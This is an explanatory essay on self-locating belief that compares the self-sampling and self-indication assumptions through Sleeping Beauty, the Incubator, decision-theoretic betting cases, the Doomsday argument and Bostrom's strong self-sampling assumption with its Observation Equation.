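# Self-sampling and self-indication assumptions in anthropic reasoning for agents that make decisions

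## Uncertainty about which observer you are

Anthropic reasoning concerns what a person can infer from the fact that they exist, and from the place and time at which they find themselves. It matters in cosmology, where rival theories can imply different numbers of observers, and for any agent that may have copies or may have forgotten an earlier awakening. Philosophers discuss much the same subject under the name "self-locating belief". Two rules dominate the literature. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is what "self-indexing assumption" should be taken to mean, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. The two rules give different answers in two thought experiments, which are the focus of much of the argument between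 their defenders.

### Sleeping Beauty and the Incubator

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to the following case. On Sunday, researchers put a woman to sleep. They toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, she then sleeps through the rest of the experiment. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday's awakening, and they wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel alike, nobody tells her the day, and she knew the rules on Sunday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

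The puzzle needs only a sleeper who believes the researchers' description of the set-up, whether or not such a drug exists. Elga sketched two quick answers. The sleeper should say 1/2 because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake, or 1/3 because over many runs of the experiment only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Defenders of these answers are called halfers and thirders, and they still disagree. Zhang (2026) defended 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* in March, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) arrived at 1/3 in October.

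The second story is the Incubator, which Nick Bostrom described in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes one room with one person inside. On tails it makes two rooms with one person in each. The rooms are dark, and everyone the machine creates knows the whole set-up. If you are in one of the rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed tails, and how likely is it that you are in room 2, which exists only on tails? Bostrom gives the occupant of room 1 a black beard and the occupant of room 2 a white one, so that each can tell which room he is in when the lights come on. He also stipulates that the machine is mindless and so not an observer, because an extra observer would change the count.

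Bostrom's original version of the Incubator uses the opposite labels, with two rooms on heads. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, puts the two rooms on tails, which makes the Incubator match Sleeping Beauty. From here on, tails always gives the larger number of observers or awakenings.

The stories share a structure, but Beauty had an opinion about the coin on Sunday, so one can ask whether anything has happened since to justify changing it. The people in the Incubator have no earlier opinion to revise, because they face the question from the moment they come into existence.

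### Worlds, centres and moments

When Beauty wakes, she lacks indexical information, which is information about who, where or when one is, beyond what the world as a whole is like. The philosopher John Perry gave the standard everyday example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes at length. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody with a torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and saw to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

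David Lewis's example of two gods answers the objection that Perry was also missing some ordinary fact about the shop. The gods know every truth about the world they live in. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other sits on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. No further description of the world would help, because they already have the full description.

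Lewis's remedy was to spread belief over centred worlds. A centred world, or centre for short, is a possible world w with a marked time t and person i, written ⟨w, t, i⟩. The gods know w but are unsure of i. Beauty, on waking, is unsure of both w and t, and she has three centres to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. The last two belong to the same possible world and, as Elga notes, differ only in her position in time. The Incubator also has three centres, one on heads and two on tails.

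A whole person is too large a unit for some purposes, so *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of Bostrom's book, defines an observer-moment as a brief time-segment of an observer. In its example, Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he cannot retain memories for long. Posters in both rooms explain the arrangement. He knows which person he is but can still wonder which room he is in now. Bostrom finds it plausible that he should be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1, because he spends 2/3 of his moments there. A moment can last five seconds or an hour, as long as all moments are the same length and fine-grained enough for the problem.

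In the Incubator, tails doubles the number of people. In Sleeping Beauty, there is one person however the coin lands, and tails doubles the number of awakenings. A rule that counts people and a rule that counts moments may therefore agree about one case but not the other.

Two terms from ordinary probability complete the vocabulary. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as the 1/6 that most people would give to a six on the next throw of a die. Conditioning is the usual way of revising credences in the light of evidence. On learning E, your new credence in A becomes

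P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

If you learn that the die shows an even number, your credence in a six rises to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

Lewis thought that moving from worlds to centred worlds would change "very little" in decision theory, but updating turned out to be harder to adapt. A professor with a noon meeting may be certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so if he only conditioned, he could never come to believe that noon had arrived, and he would miss the meeting. Conditioning suits propositions whose truth value stays fixed while evidence comes in, but "it is not yet noon" becomes false at noon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is now general consensus that conditioning needs some amendment or supplement, but not about which one. Beauty has the same problem as the professor, since on Sunday she was certain that it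 was Sunday. The people in the Incubator face a harder problem because they have no earlier credences to revise.

### What the fair coin leaves open

It is tempting to think that the coin settles everything, since everybody agrees that it is fair. Consider what its fairness does settle in the Incubator. Room 2 has an occupant if and only if the coin lands tails, so the probability that somebody is in room 2 is 1/2. "I am in room 2" is a stronger claim, and its probability is a product:

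P(I am in room 2) = P(tails) × P(I am in room 2 | tails).

Let t and q be the two factors. The fairness of the coin has no bearing on q, because on tails both rooms are certainly occupied and no lottery assigned you to one of them. Most writers set q at 1/2 by a principle of indifference, because the two occupants have exactly the same evidence. This is a separate assumption about self-location, though a modest one. Elga calls his own version "highly restricted" because it compares only centres that lie in the same world and feel the same from inside.

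The other factor, t, looks safer. Under the Principal Principle, a widely accepted norm named by Lewis, your credence should match a chance that you know. But Bostrom points out that the norm has an exception for people with other relevant information, such as someone who has seen the coin land. Is the discovery that you exist, or that you are awake, also relevant information? SSA and SIA give t different values in the dark room, though neither involves a mistake about the coin. SSA leaves t at 1/2, so the probability of being in room 2 is 1/4. SIA gives the three centres equal weight, which raises t to 2/3 and the probability of room 2 to 1/3.

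Nor can one keep the two matters apart by declaring that the coin gets 1/2 come what may. Suppose the lights come on and you see a white beard. You are in room 2, and the coin certainly landed tails. If one possible discovery would raise your credence in tails, the other has to lower it. By conditioning,

P(tails | I am in room 1) = t(1 − q) / (1 − tq),

which is smaller than t whenever t and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1. With q at 1/2, a person who began at 1/2 drops to 1/3, and a person who began at 2/3 drops to 1/2. The argument does rely on conditioning on a fact about one's own location, and some halfers refuse that step. Anyone who accepts it has to give up 1/2 either before the lights come on or after.

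### Judging an act and judging a plan

Even a complete set of credences does not determine what a person in the dark room should do. Suppose the machine offers everyone it creates the same bet. Each ticket earns a charity $3 if the coin landed tails and costs it $4 if the coin landed heads, and everybody cares only about the charity's total. Armstrong stresses that this last condition matters because selfish copies may choose differently. The two people created if the coin landed tails are exact copies and will choose alike.

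Under causal decision theory (CDT), you evaluate an act by what it causes, holding your copies' choices fixed. Taking your ticket does not cause your copy to take hers, so on tails you credit yourself with $3. If your credence in tails is 1/2, the ticket is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −$0.50, and you refuse it. If your credence is 2/3, it is worth about $0.67, and you accept.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what is likely given that you do it. Given that you take the ticket, your copy takes hers as well, so on tails the charity gains $6. The ticket is then worth +$1 to someone with credence 1/2 in tails and about +$2.67 to someone with credence 2/3, so both accept. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the contrast in general terms in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, for an agent who cannot tell several decision points apart. Under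 CDT she can depart from her strategy at the present point while keeping to it at the others, whereas under EDT a departure now is a departure at all of them.

One can also calculate each plan's expected value before the machine starts. The plan "take the ticket" loses $4 on heads and earns $6 on tails, for an average of +$1, and the plan "refuse" earns nothing. Taking the ticket is therefore ex ante optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected value as judged before the situation begins. This calculation uses the chance of the coin and the number of tickets, and doesn't require a credence about which room one is in. The causal reasoner with credence 1/2 thus refuses, from inside the room, a bet that she would have wanted herself to take when judging beforehand.

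The two standpoints can assign different values to an act even when both recommend it. If a plan brings you to a junction only once in a hundred times, and turning left there would gain you 1, the turn is worth 1 when you judge it at the junction and 0.01 when you judge it at the outset. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, grant that judging from the junction may suit human beings, who care about their current selves. They argue that judging from the outset is better for teams and for AI agents, which people may run as several instances that do not share what they know.

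Which plan looks best beforehand can depend on when the plan is made, though. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and you may also take an open box containing $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes only the closed one, which is also the plan that looks best in advance. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the predictor based its prediction on your DNA at birth, a causal reasoner who plans at any later time will still plan to take both. They avoid this problem by assessing plans evidentially.

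Updateless decision theory makes the advance judgement into a rule for acting. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the name came later. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact form. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every possible policy f, meaning every complete assignment of acts to observations, and computes

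EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where E ranges over the ways things might go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the best policy, and when an observation arrives she simply looks up the act that this policy prescribes. In the Incubator she takes the ticket.

EDT also takes the ticket, so distinguishing the theories requires another case, such as counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Causal and evidential reasoners update on having seen heads, after which paying only loses them $100. Both refuse, although both would have endorsed paying if asked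 before the toss, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* observes.

A choice in these cases therefore depends on how the agent forms beliefs about where it is and on what it thinks its act implies for the other points at which it might be choosing. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) keep these two separate. Which rule should the agent use to form its beliefs, and should that depend on how it makes decisions?

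The second question would be odd to ask about most beliefs, but there are reasons to ask it here. The causal reasoner with credence 1/2 in tails turned down a good ticket. Changing either her credence or her decision theory would have corrected this, but changing both can lead to a bad choice. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017) describes a version of Sleeping Beauty in which Left pays 5 on heads and Right pays 2 at each awakening on tails. Judged in advance, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. A thirder who follows EDT values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3 and chooses Right, because she has counted the second tails awakening twice, once in her credence and once in what she takes her choice to imply. Armstrong notes that an evidential reasoner using SSA generally acts like a causal reasoner using SIA, so an observer who saw only their choices could not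 tell which rule either of them held. Cooper and colleagues look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT would recommend the plan that is best in advance. Their approach is hard to reconcile with the common view that a credence should depend only on one's evidence.

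## The self-sampling assumption for whole observers

In the Incubator's dark room, SSA keeps the probability of heads at 1/2. It also implies an answer for when the lights come on, and most objections to SSA concern that second answer.

### The rule and its two steps

In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), Bostrom proposed SSA as a replacement for the various "anthropic principles" then in use. His *Anthropic Bias* (2002) defines the rule as reasoning "as if one were a random sample" from all the observers in one's reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself for this purpose. For now, we assume that this class contains every observer who ever lives.

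SSA is a rule for assigning values to probabilities of the form P(I am an observer of such a kind | the world is like this). It does not require any actual sampling. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, says that the rule does not depend on a time-travelling stork that might have dropped you anywhere in history. *Typicality Defended* (2007), by the physicist Don Page, likewise says that no physical process selects observers, but that it is legitimate to calculate as if one did.

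*Anthropic decision theory* (2011), an earlier paper by Armstrong, makes it explicit that the sampling takes place inside each possible world. That gives the rule two steps. First, give every world the probability it has on ordinary grounds, such as the fairness of a coin, without regard to how many observers it contains. Then divide that probability equally among the world's observers. If world w has probability P(w) and N(w) observers in the reference class, your credence in being any particular one of them is P(w)/N(w). Suppose you now learn something about yourself that is true of n(w) of those observers. Your new credence in w is proportional to

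P(w) × n(w)/N(w).

In the Incubator, you have probability 1/2 of being the single occupant on heads and 1/4 of being each of the two occupants on tails. Learning that you are in room 1 therefore raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

You learn that you are in Room 1, which was certain on heads and had a probability of only 1/2 on tails. An outsider who learned only that someone was in Room 1 would learn nothing about the coin, because the room is occupied either way.

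The effect grows with the number of observers. In Bostrom's 2001 version (with his coin labels reversed to match those used here), heads fills one cell and tails fills a hundred. A person who learns she is in cell 1 should then be 100/101 (about 99%) confident of heads. Bostrom compares her to someone who draws ball number 1 from an urn that holds either one ball or a hundred numbered balls. The ball was still drawn at random even after its number is read, and Bostrom holds that you should likewise keep treating yourself as a random observer after you learn exactly which observer you are. This is a much stronger claim than that people who don't know their position should spread their credence evenly.

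### Prisoners and emeralds

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom begins his case for the rule with an example that hardly anyone disputes. A dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this but cannot see the outside of his own cell. The natural answer is that each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. How the prisoners came to be in their cells doesn't matter as long as it gives them no clue about the color.

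One can try to support that answer by comparing bets. If all hundred prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, but if they all toss a coin, only about fifty do. Bostrom points out that this is not yet an argument for SSA. A list that correctly told each prisoner by name which color to bet on would win all hundred bets, but nobody in the dungeon knows enough to pick the right list. The cruder rule "be certain of whatever holds for most people" also wins ninety bets. However, its followers would stake any sum at any odds, and the ten in red cells could never learn their mistake by conditioning because they began with zero credence in being in a red cell.

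The better version of the argument uses betting prices. Suppose all the prisoners have the same credence, as they should with the same evidence, and each will buy or sell a $1 ticket on blue at a price equal to that credence. At 95 cents, a bookmaker sells a ticket to everyone, collects $95 and pays out $90. At 80 cents, he buys from everyone for $80 and collects $90. He can guarantee himself a profit from the group at any price except 90 cents. This is a fair argument for 90%, but it does little to single out SSA. The prisoners know everything about their world except their places in it, so SIA and a modest principle of indifference also give 90%.

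Two examples by the philosopher John Leslie apply SSA to broader reference classes. In the first, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a much later one. You have an emerald and do not know which century you are in. Leslie thinks you should bet on the later one, which suggests that people who live at different times can share a reference class. In the second, three humans of one sex are raised in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are female, but not whether the small or the large group is female. If the two arrangements were equally likely beforehand, SSA gives a probability of 5000/5003 that the large group is female. Leslie rejects the objection that a woman was bound to find herself female under either arrangement. If he is right, men and women also share a reference class.

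Each of Leslie's examples contains 5,003 people whichever hypothesis is true. The support for SSA is weaker in the Incubator, where the number of people is uncertain. The argument from the two beards shows only which way your credence moves. The figure of 2/3 also depends on a starting credence of 1/2 in the dark, which SIA rejects.

### Testing theories of a very large universe

The other main argument for SSA comes from cosmology. If the universe is big enough and random enough, every possible human observation occurs somewhere in it. For example, black holes emit radiation at random, so one has a tiny but positive probability of emitting a human brain in any given state, including that of someone reading an instrument that does not exist. Bostrom calls such accidental products "freak observers".

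Two theories of a universe like this might disagree about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. T1 puts it at about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and T2 puts it at 3.1 kelvin. If T2 is true, there will still be freak observers who seem to measure 2.7 kelvin. The evidence "somebody observes 2.7 kelvin" therefore has a probability of about 1 on both theories, and conditioning on it barely changes their relative probabilities. The same would be true of any other observation, so astronomers could not use observations to decide between any two theories of a sufficiently large universe, which is absurd.

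*The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of Bostrom's book, proposes a solution. Our evidence is stronger than "somebody observes 2.7 kelvin", because we know that we observe it. To use this evidence, we need its probability on each theory, and SSA equates that probability with the fraction of all observers who would observe 2.7 kelvin if the theory were true. These observers include nearly everybody who makes the measurement properly if T1 is true, but only the deluded and those in very unusual places if T2 is true. If the fractions were, say, one half on T1 and one in a trillion on T2, our observation would multiply the odds of T1 against T2 by 500 billion.

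Bostrom finds the same reasoning in a dispute in physics. In 1895 Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain why our surroundings are so orderly (low in entropy). He suggested that the universe is in a disordered equilibrium, that chance fluctuations create pockets of order, and that we live in such a pocket because life could not exist elsewhere. The usual objection is that our pocket is far larger than life requires. A defender of Boltzmann can answer that a vast universe will contain a few large pockets with observers in them, so nothing we see contradicts the theory. Under SSA, this answer fails because small fluctuations are so much more common than large ones that nearly all observers would live in small pockets, which makes our observations extremely improbable on Boltzmann's theory.

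This is the stronger of the two arguments for SSA, but it shows only that we need some rule for turning fractions of observers into probabilities. Bostrom claims only that science needs SSA "or something like it". T1 and T2 may well imply the same total number of observers, in which case SIA favours T1 by the same factor. The calculation also assumes a finite number of observers, since a fraction of an infinite population has no standard definition.

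### The Doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies to the human race the same reasoning that raised the room 1 occupant's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and the result is alarming. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of Bostrom's book, the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

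Number all human beings in order of birth. Bostrom puts the birth rank of people alive today at about 60 billion. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts it nearer 50 billion and notes that the figure depends on which prehistoric creatures count as human. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the like makes these equally probable. By SSA, your rank is like a random draw from the numbers 1 to N, where N is the total:

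P(my rank is 60 billion | N) = 1/N.

Your rank is thus a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct. With equal priors, the probability of the smaller total rises from 1/2 to 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. An optimist who initially gave the smaller total a 5% probability ends up at 98%. The exact rank cancels out, so it doesn't matter here whether it is 50 or 60 billion.

Gott's version leaves out the prior probabilities. He assumes that we are at a random point in the sequence of births, and infers with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to be born. Bostrom rejects this because other evidence matters too. For example, someone who has just loaded a truck with explosives to blow up Stonehenge should not estimate how long it will last from its age alone. Leslie's version, calculated above, includes such evidence in the priors.

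A small total need not mean an early catastrophe. The population might shrink and then last for millions of years, or our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong to the reference class. Even so, it would be remarkable to learn so much about the future from a birth rank, and the argument depends on the premise that P(rank | N) = 1/N. In the Incubator, one can defend the corresponding premise by imagining a minute of darkness before the lights come on. It is hard to imagine a similar minute for Doomsday, when you know everything relevant about nuclear weapons and asteroids but have no idea when in human history you live. Bostrom tries to construct one by supposing that there are many alien species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers. He concludes that this fails because you would still know your rank among humans. Sceptics can therefore reject the Doomsday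 premise without contradicting what they believe about the Incubator.

Aliens also cause a more direct problem for the doomsday argument. Suppose you know that half of all civilisations end after 200 billion members and half after 200 trillion, and that all their members are in your reference class. Before considering your rank, you should think you are a thousand times more likely to belong to a large civilisation than a small one, because the large ones contain a thousand times as many observers. But an early rank is a thousand times rarer among members of large civilisations. The two factors cancel, so the probability that your own civilisation ends early is still 1/2. Bostrom accepts that the argument fails when there are many civilisations.

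A milder version survives if you do not know what proportion of civilisations end early. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* works this version out and attributes it to Carter's own principles. Let x be the proportion that end early. The fraction of all observers who are among the first 200 billion of their species is then

1 / (1000 − 999x),

which grows with x. An early rank is therefore evidence that early extinction is common. If every value of x was equally probable to begin with, *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calculates that the probability of early extinction for us rises from 50% to about 86%. Other priors in the paper give results from 66% to 97%. SIA, by contrast, cancels the original thousandfold shift completely.

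### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom applies the reasoning of the doomsday argument to a case where the conclusion is much harder to believe. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them that they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy. If Eve became pregnant, they would be the first two of billions of people, an extraordinary coincidence, whereas if she did not, they would be the only two people ever. Given SSA, the serpent's reasoning is valid, and the risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion.

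Adam then finds a use for this. He is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary probability of such a deer is one in ten thousand. Suppose that a child would lead to two billion people in all. The probability of being one of the first two is 1 if the deer comes and one in a billion if it does not. The odds on the deer are then

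(1/10,000) × 1 to (9,999/10,000) × (1/1,000,000,000),

or about 100,000 to 1. Adam can put his feet up and wait. In a third story, the couple use the same trick on a deck of cards that Adam has already shuffled, and so appear to control the past.

Bostrom replies that SSA does not give Adam the power to make a deer come. A falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it, and Adam's resolution is likewise only a sign, to him, that a deer will come. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer coming at one in ten thousand. To work out what would have happened if Adam had made the resolution, Bostrom considers the possible world most like ours in its laws and its history up to that morning, with only the resolution added. The deer in that world are where they would have been anyway, so almost certainly none limps past.

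Bostrom says Adam could not follow this reasoning and give up his hope of a deer, because we know that billions of people came after him and he does not. For all Adam knows, we may never exist, so he has no reason to adopt our opinions. He is rational but mistaken, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue. Any method of reasoning with probabilities will mislead some people in exceptional positions, and the position of the first two humans is as exceptional as any.

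The reply deals with the charge of magic but leaves Adam's confidence in place. Bostrom admits that this confidence is deeply counterintuitive, and suggests that the lesson may be to look for another version of SSA. His story of Quantum Joe shows the same difficulty without involving intentions. Joe, the only observer so far, builds a device that outputs a random digit. If the digit is zero, he will remain the only observer ever. Otherwise, a machine will make ten thousand clones of him. The physical chance of a zero is 10%, but by SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of it before he presses the button. Bostrom argues that this does not violate the Principal Principle, because the principle makes an exception for the kind of extra information Joe has about his own position. That makes the view consistent, but Joe's confidence in a future event is still far from the chance quantum physics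 gives it.

Agents with enough power could try Adam's method on a large scale. Bostrom imagines a world government that faces a series of possible dangerous gamma-ray bursts, each with a probability of 90%. It resolves to found enough space colonies after each burst to multiply the total number of humans many times. Given SSA, the government should become confident that the bursts will not come. EDT favours the plan if the bursts are bad enough, since adopting it is evidence that they will not come. CDT rejects it if the resolution has no causal influence on the bursts.

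### Who counts as an observer?

All these results depend on who is in the reference class, which the definition of SSA leaves open. Bostrom shows this by varying the contents of room 2. If you know you are in room 1, and tails would have put another man in room 2, your credence in heads should be 2/3. If tails would have put a rock there, it should be 1/2, because you could not have found yourself being a rock. If tails would have put a chimpanzee, a Neanderthal or a superintelligent computer there, SSA gives no answer until we decide whether the reference class includes them. Bostrom's other borderline cases include people who don't know about the experiment and people who could reason about their position but happen not to.

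In many problems, it makes no difference whether certain creatures count as observers. If polar bears occupy ten of the dungeon's blue cells and count as observers, you start with a credence of 90/100 in blue and move to 80/90 on noticing that you are not a bear. If they don't count, you start at 80/90. This is because credence in a world is proportional to P(w) × n(w)/N(w), and N(w) cancels if it is the same in every world. When N(w) varies between worlds, the definition of the class can matter a great deal, even if the doubtful creatures exist either way. For example, ten chimpanzees might live outside the Incubator's rooms however the coin lands. If they don't count, a person in room 1 should have a credence of 2/3 in heads. If they do, the totals are 11 and 12 instead of 1 and 2, and her credence should be 12/23, or about 52%.

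Doomsday is a problem of this second kind. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* describes two overlapping Doomsday calculations that one person can run, one for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo*. Leslie thought one could choose the reference class to suit the question, much as one can choose to count only the red balls in an urn, and that suitable prior probabilities would prevent silly results.

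*The Doomsday Argument* contains a counterexample. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25% chance of this happening before 2100. You could update on your position among all humans or on your position among those who know about Crick and Watson. The two calculations give different answers for the same event and the same prior, and no choice of prior will make them agree. A class that contained only people born today or later would be worse, since it would make extinction look imminent to every generation. The class therefore cannot be so wide that it includes rocks or so narrow that it leaves out everyone born before you. Bostrom finds many possible classes between those limits, and he eventually allows a single thinker to use different classes at different times.

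## The strong self-sampling assumption and the choice of reference class

SSA treats a whole life as a single draw, so it ignores what most people know about which part of their life they are now in. Bostrom starts from this omission to resolve the problems raised by the stories of the serpent, the wounded deer and Quantum Joe. He applies the sampling rule to observer-moments instead of observers, and then lets different moments of the same person belong to different reference classes.

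### Sampling moments

The idea of sampling moments appeared on the Everything mailing list, an online forum about theories of many universes, the year before Bostrom's thesis. In *Re* (1999), a message of 18 May, a contributor suggested a "Strong Self-Sampling Assumption" about "observer-instants". The contributor objected that the word "observer" brings in personal identity, since it assumes that I am the same observer today as yesterday. That causes trouble once machines can copy people. If a machine makes a hundred indistinguishable copies of me, I may be much more likely to be at an instant just after the copying than at the instant just before it. Someone who counts observers must first decide how many observers the machine has made.

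In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom defines the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) as the principle that one should reason "as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample" from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In the simplest application, Mr Amnesiac spends two thirds of his observer-moments in Room 1, so he should be 2/3 confident that he is there now.

SSA doesn't answer Mr Amnesiac's question, because he is the only observer. The two rules give different answers if we replace him with two people, one who spends two hours in Room 1 and one who spends an hour in Room 2. Both are in the dark, and neither can remember how long they have been there. Under SSA, each should assign probability 1/2 to being in Room 1, since one of the two observers is there. SSSA again gives 2/3. Bostrom defends this figure by imagining that the two people have to bet every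 five minutes. If each ticket pays $1 to a person in Room 1, they buy 24 winning tickets and 12 losing ones, and together they break even at a price of 24/36 of a dollar, or about 67 cents.

The length of a moment makes no difference to these answers, because shorter moments raise the count in both rooms by the same factor. How we measure the length might matter, though. Bostrom suggests dividing observers into segments of equal subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking and experience that takes place, not how long an interval seems to last. If two similar minds run on computers of different speeds, the faster computer produces more moments per second. So if Mr Amnesiac's mind ran twice as fast in Room 2, he would have as many moments there as in Room 1 and his credence would fall to 1/2. *Forecast for the Next Eon* uses the same idea to allow for beings with different metabolic rates.

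Betting does not settle which measure is right, because the number of bets in each room depends on how the bookmaker schedules them. A bookmaker who calls every five minutes by the clock sells twice as many tickets in Room 1, while one who calls after every thousand thoughts sells equal numbers in both rooms. Bostrom leaves open both this question and whether clear or intense moments should count for more than muddled ones. None of his later arguments depends on either answer.

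SSSA is "strong" because it takes into account not only which observer you are but also which part of that observer's life you are in. It is not logically stronger than SSA, since someone who accepts SSSA need not accept everything that follows from SSA. Bostrom thinks reasonable people can evaluate the extra indexical information differently, so SSSA sometimes restricts their credences less than SSA does.

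### The Incubator with the lights on

A third version of the Incubator shows how this can happen. In Bostrom's version, heads produces two people and tails produces one. The labels are swapped here, as before, so his results for tails appear as results for heads. On heads, the machine makes one person, who has a black beard. On tails, it makes two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror, after which the experiment ends. Bostrom counts one moment per person per hour, so there are two moments on heads and four on tails.

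If all these moments belong to one universal reference class, the moment of knowing that you have a black beard is one of two moments on heads and one of four on tails. A person who sees a black beard should therefore give heads a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, just as SSA recommends.

Suppose instead that the dark moments form one reference class, the moments of knowing that you have a black beard a second, and the moments of knowing that you have a white beard a third. Whichever way the coin fell, the person who sees a black beard is at the only moment in his class that occurs. His evidence had a probability of 1 given either heads or tails, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2.

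| What the person knows | Credence in heads, one class | Credence in heads, separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the beard (dark) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The beard is black | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The beard is white | 0 | 0 |

Bostrom denies that the separate classes are arbitrary, because their members have different information relevant to the coin toss. People in the dark are still wondering what color their beards are. The person who sees a black beard knows the color, and the person who sees a white one can also deduce how the coin fell.

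The same move answers the serpent's argument. Bostrom (2005) suggests putting the early moments of Adam and Eve in a different reference class from the moments of people who know whether Eve became pregnant. The early moments are then typical of their class whether or not billions of people come afterwards, so if Adam and Eve estimate a 10% risk of pregnancy from biology, their estimate should stay at 10%.

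Conditioning seems to require the person with the black beard to raise his probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when the lights come on. He could already work out in the dark what a black beard would indicate. If the coin lands heads, the only dark moment has a black beard, and if it lands tails, one of the two does. The probability of heads given "this moment has a black beard" is therefore 2/3 under either choice of reference class.

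Bostrom replies that the person never learns the proposition on which his earlier credence was conditional. In the dark, "this moment" referred to a moment in the first hour. When he looks in the mirror, the same words refer to a moment in the second hour. He has also lost his knowledge that it is the first hour, since that is no longer true. The professor who was certain that it was not yet noon had the same difficulty. Because the later evidence is not just the earlier evidence plus a fact about a beard, Bostrom concludes that the person's later credence need not match his old conditional credence.

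On this reply, people should still update as usual in ordinary cases, even though learning takes time and so always leaves them at a later moment. When you learn that a die shows an even number, your credence in a six rises to 1/3 whether or not your moments before and after the discovery share a reference class, because every even result leaves you with the same number of moments. The choice of reference class matters in the Incubator because tails adds a person.

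In that case, it lets a bookmaker make a guaranteed profit. Suppose that during the dark hour the bookmaker sells each person a ticket that pays $1 on heads, with a refund for anyone who turns out to have a white beard. Given the credences in the dark, the fair price is about 67 cents. When the lights come on, the black-bearded person thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents and will sell it back for that. There is exactly one black-bearded person whichever way the coin fell, so the bookmaker is certain to make about 17 cents.

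Bostrom claims only that separate reference classes are permissible. Someone who is willing to accept the serpent's reasoning may use one universal class and arrive at a credence of 2/3.

### The Observation Equation

To turn SSSA into a rule that works with any choice of classes, Bostrom proposes what he calls the Observation Equation:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) Σ P(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|

In this equation, h is a hypothesis and e is your evidence. Each σ is a possible observer-moment, and the sum runs over every σ of which both h and e are true. A hypothesis about the world as a whole, such as "the coin landed heads", is true of every moment in the worlds where it holds. P(w_σ) is the prior probability of w_σ, the world that contains σ. Ω_σ is the set of all possible moments in σ's reference class, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all moments in σ's world, so the denominator is the number of moments in that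 world that belong to the reference class. The constant γ is the same sum taken over every σ of which e is true, whether or not h is, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

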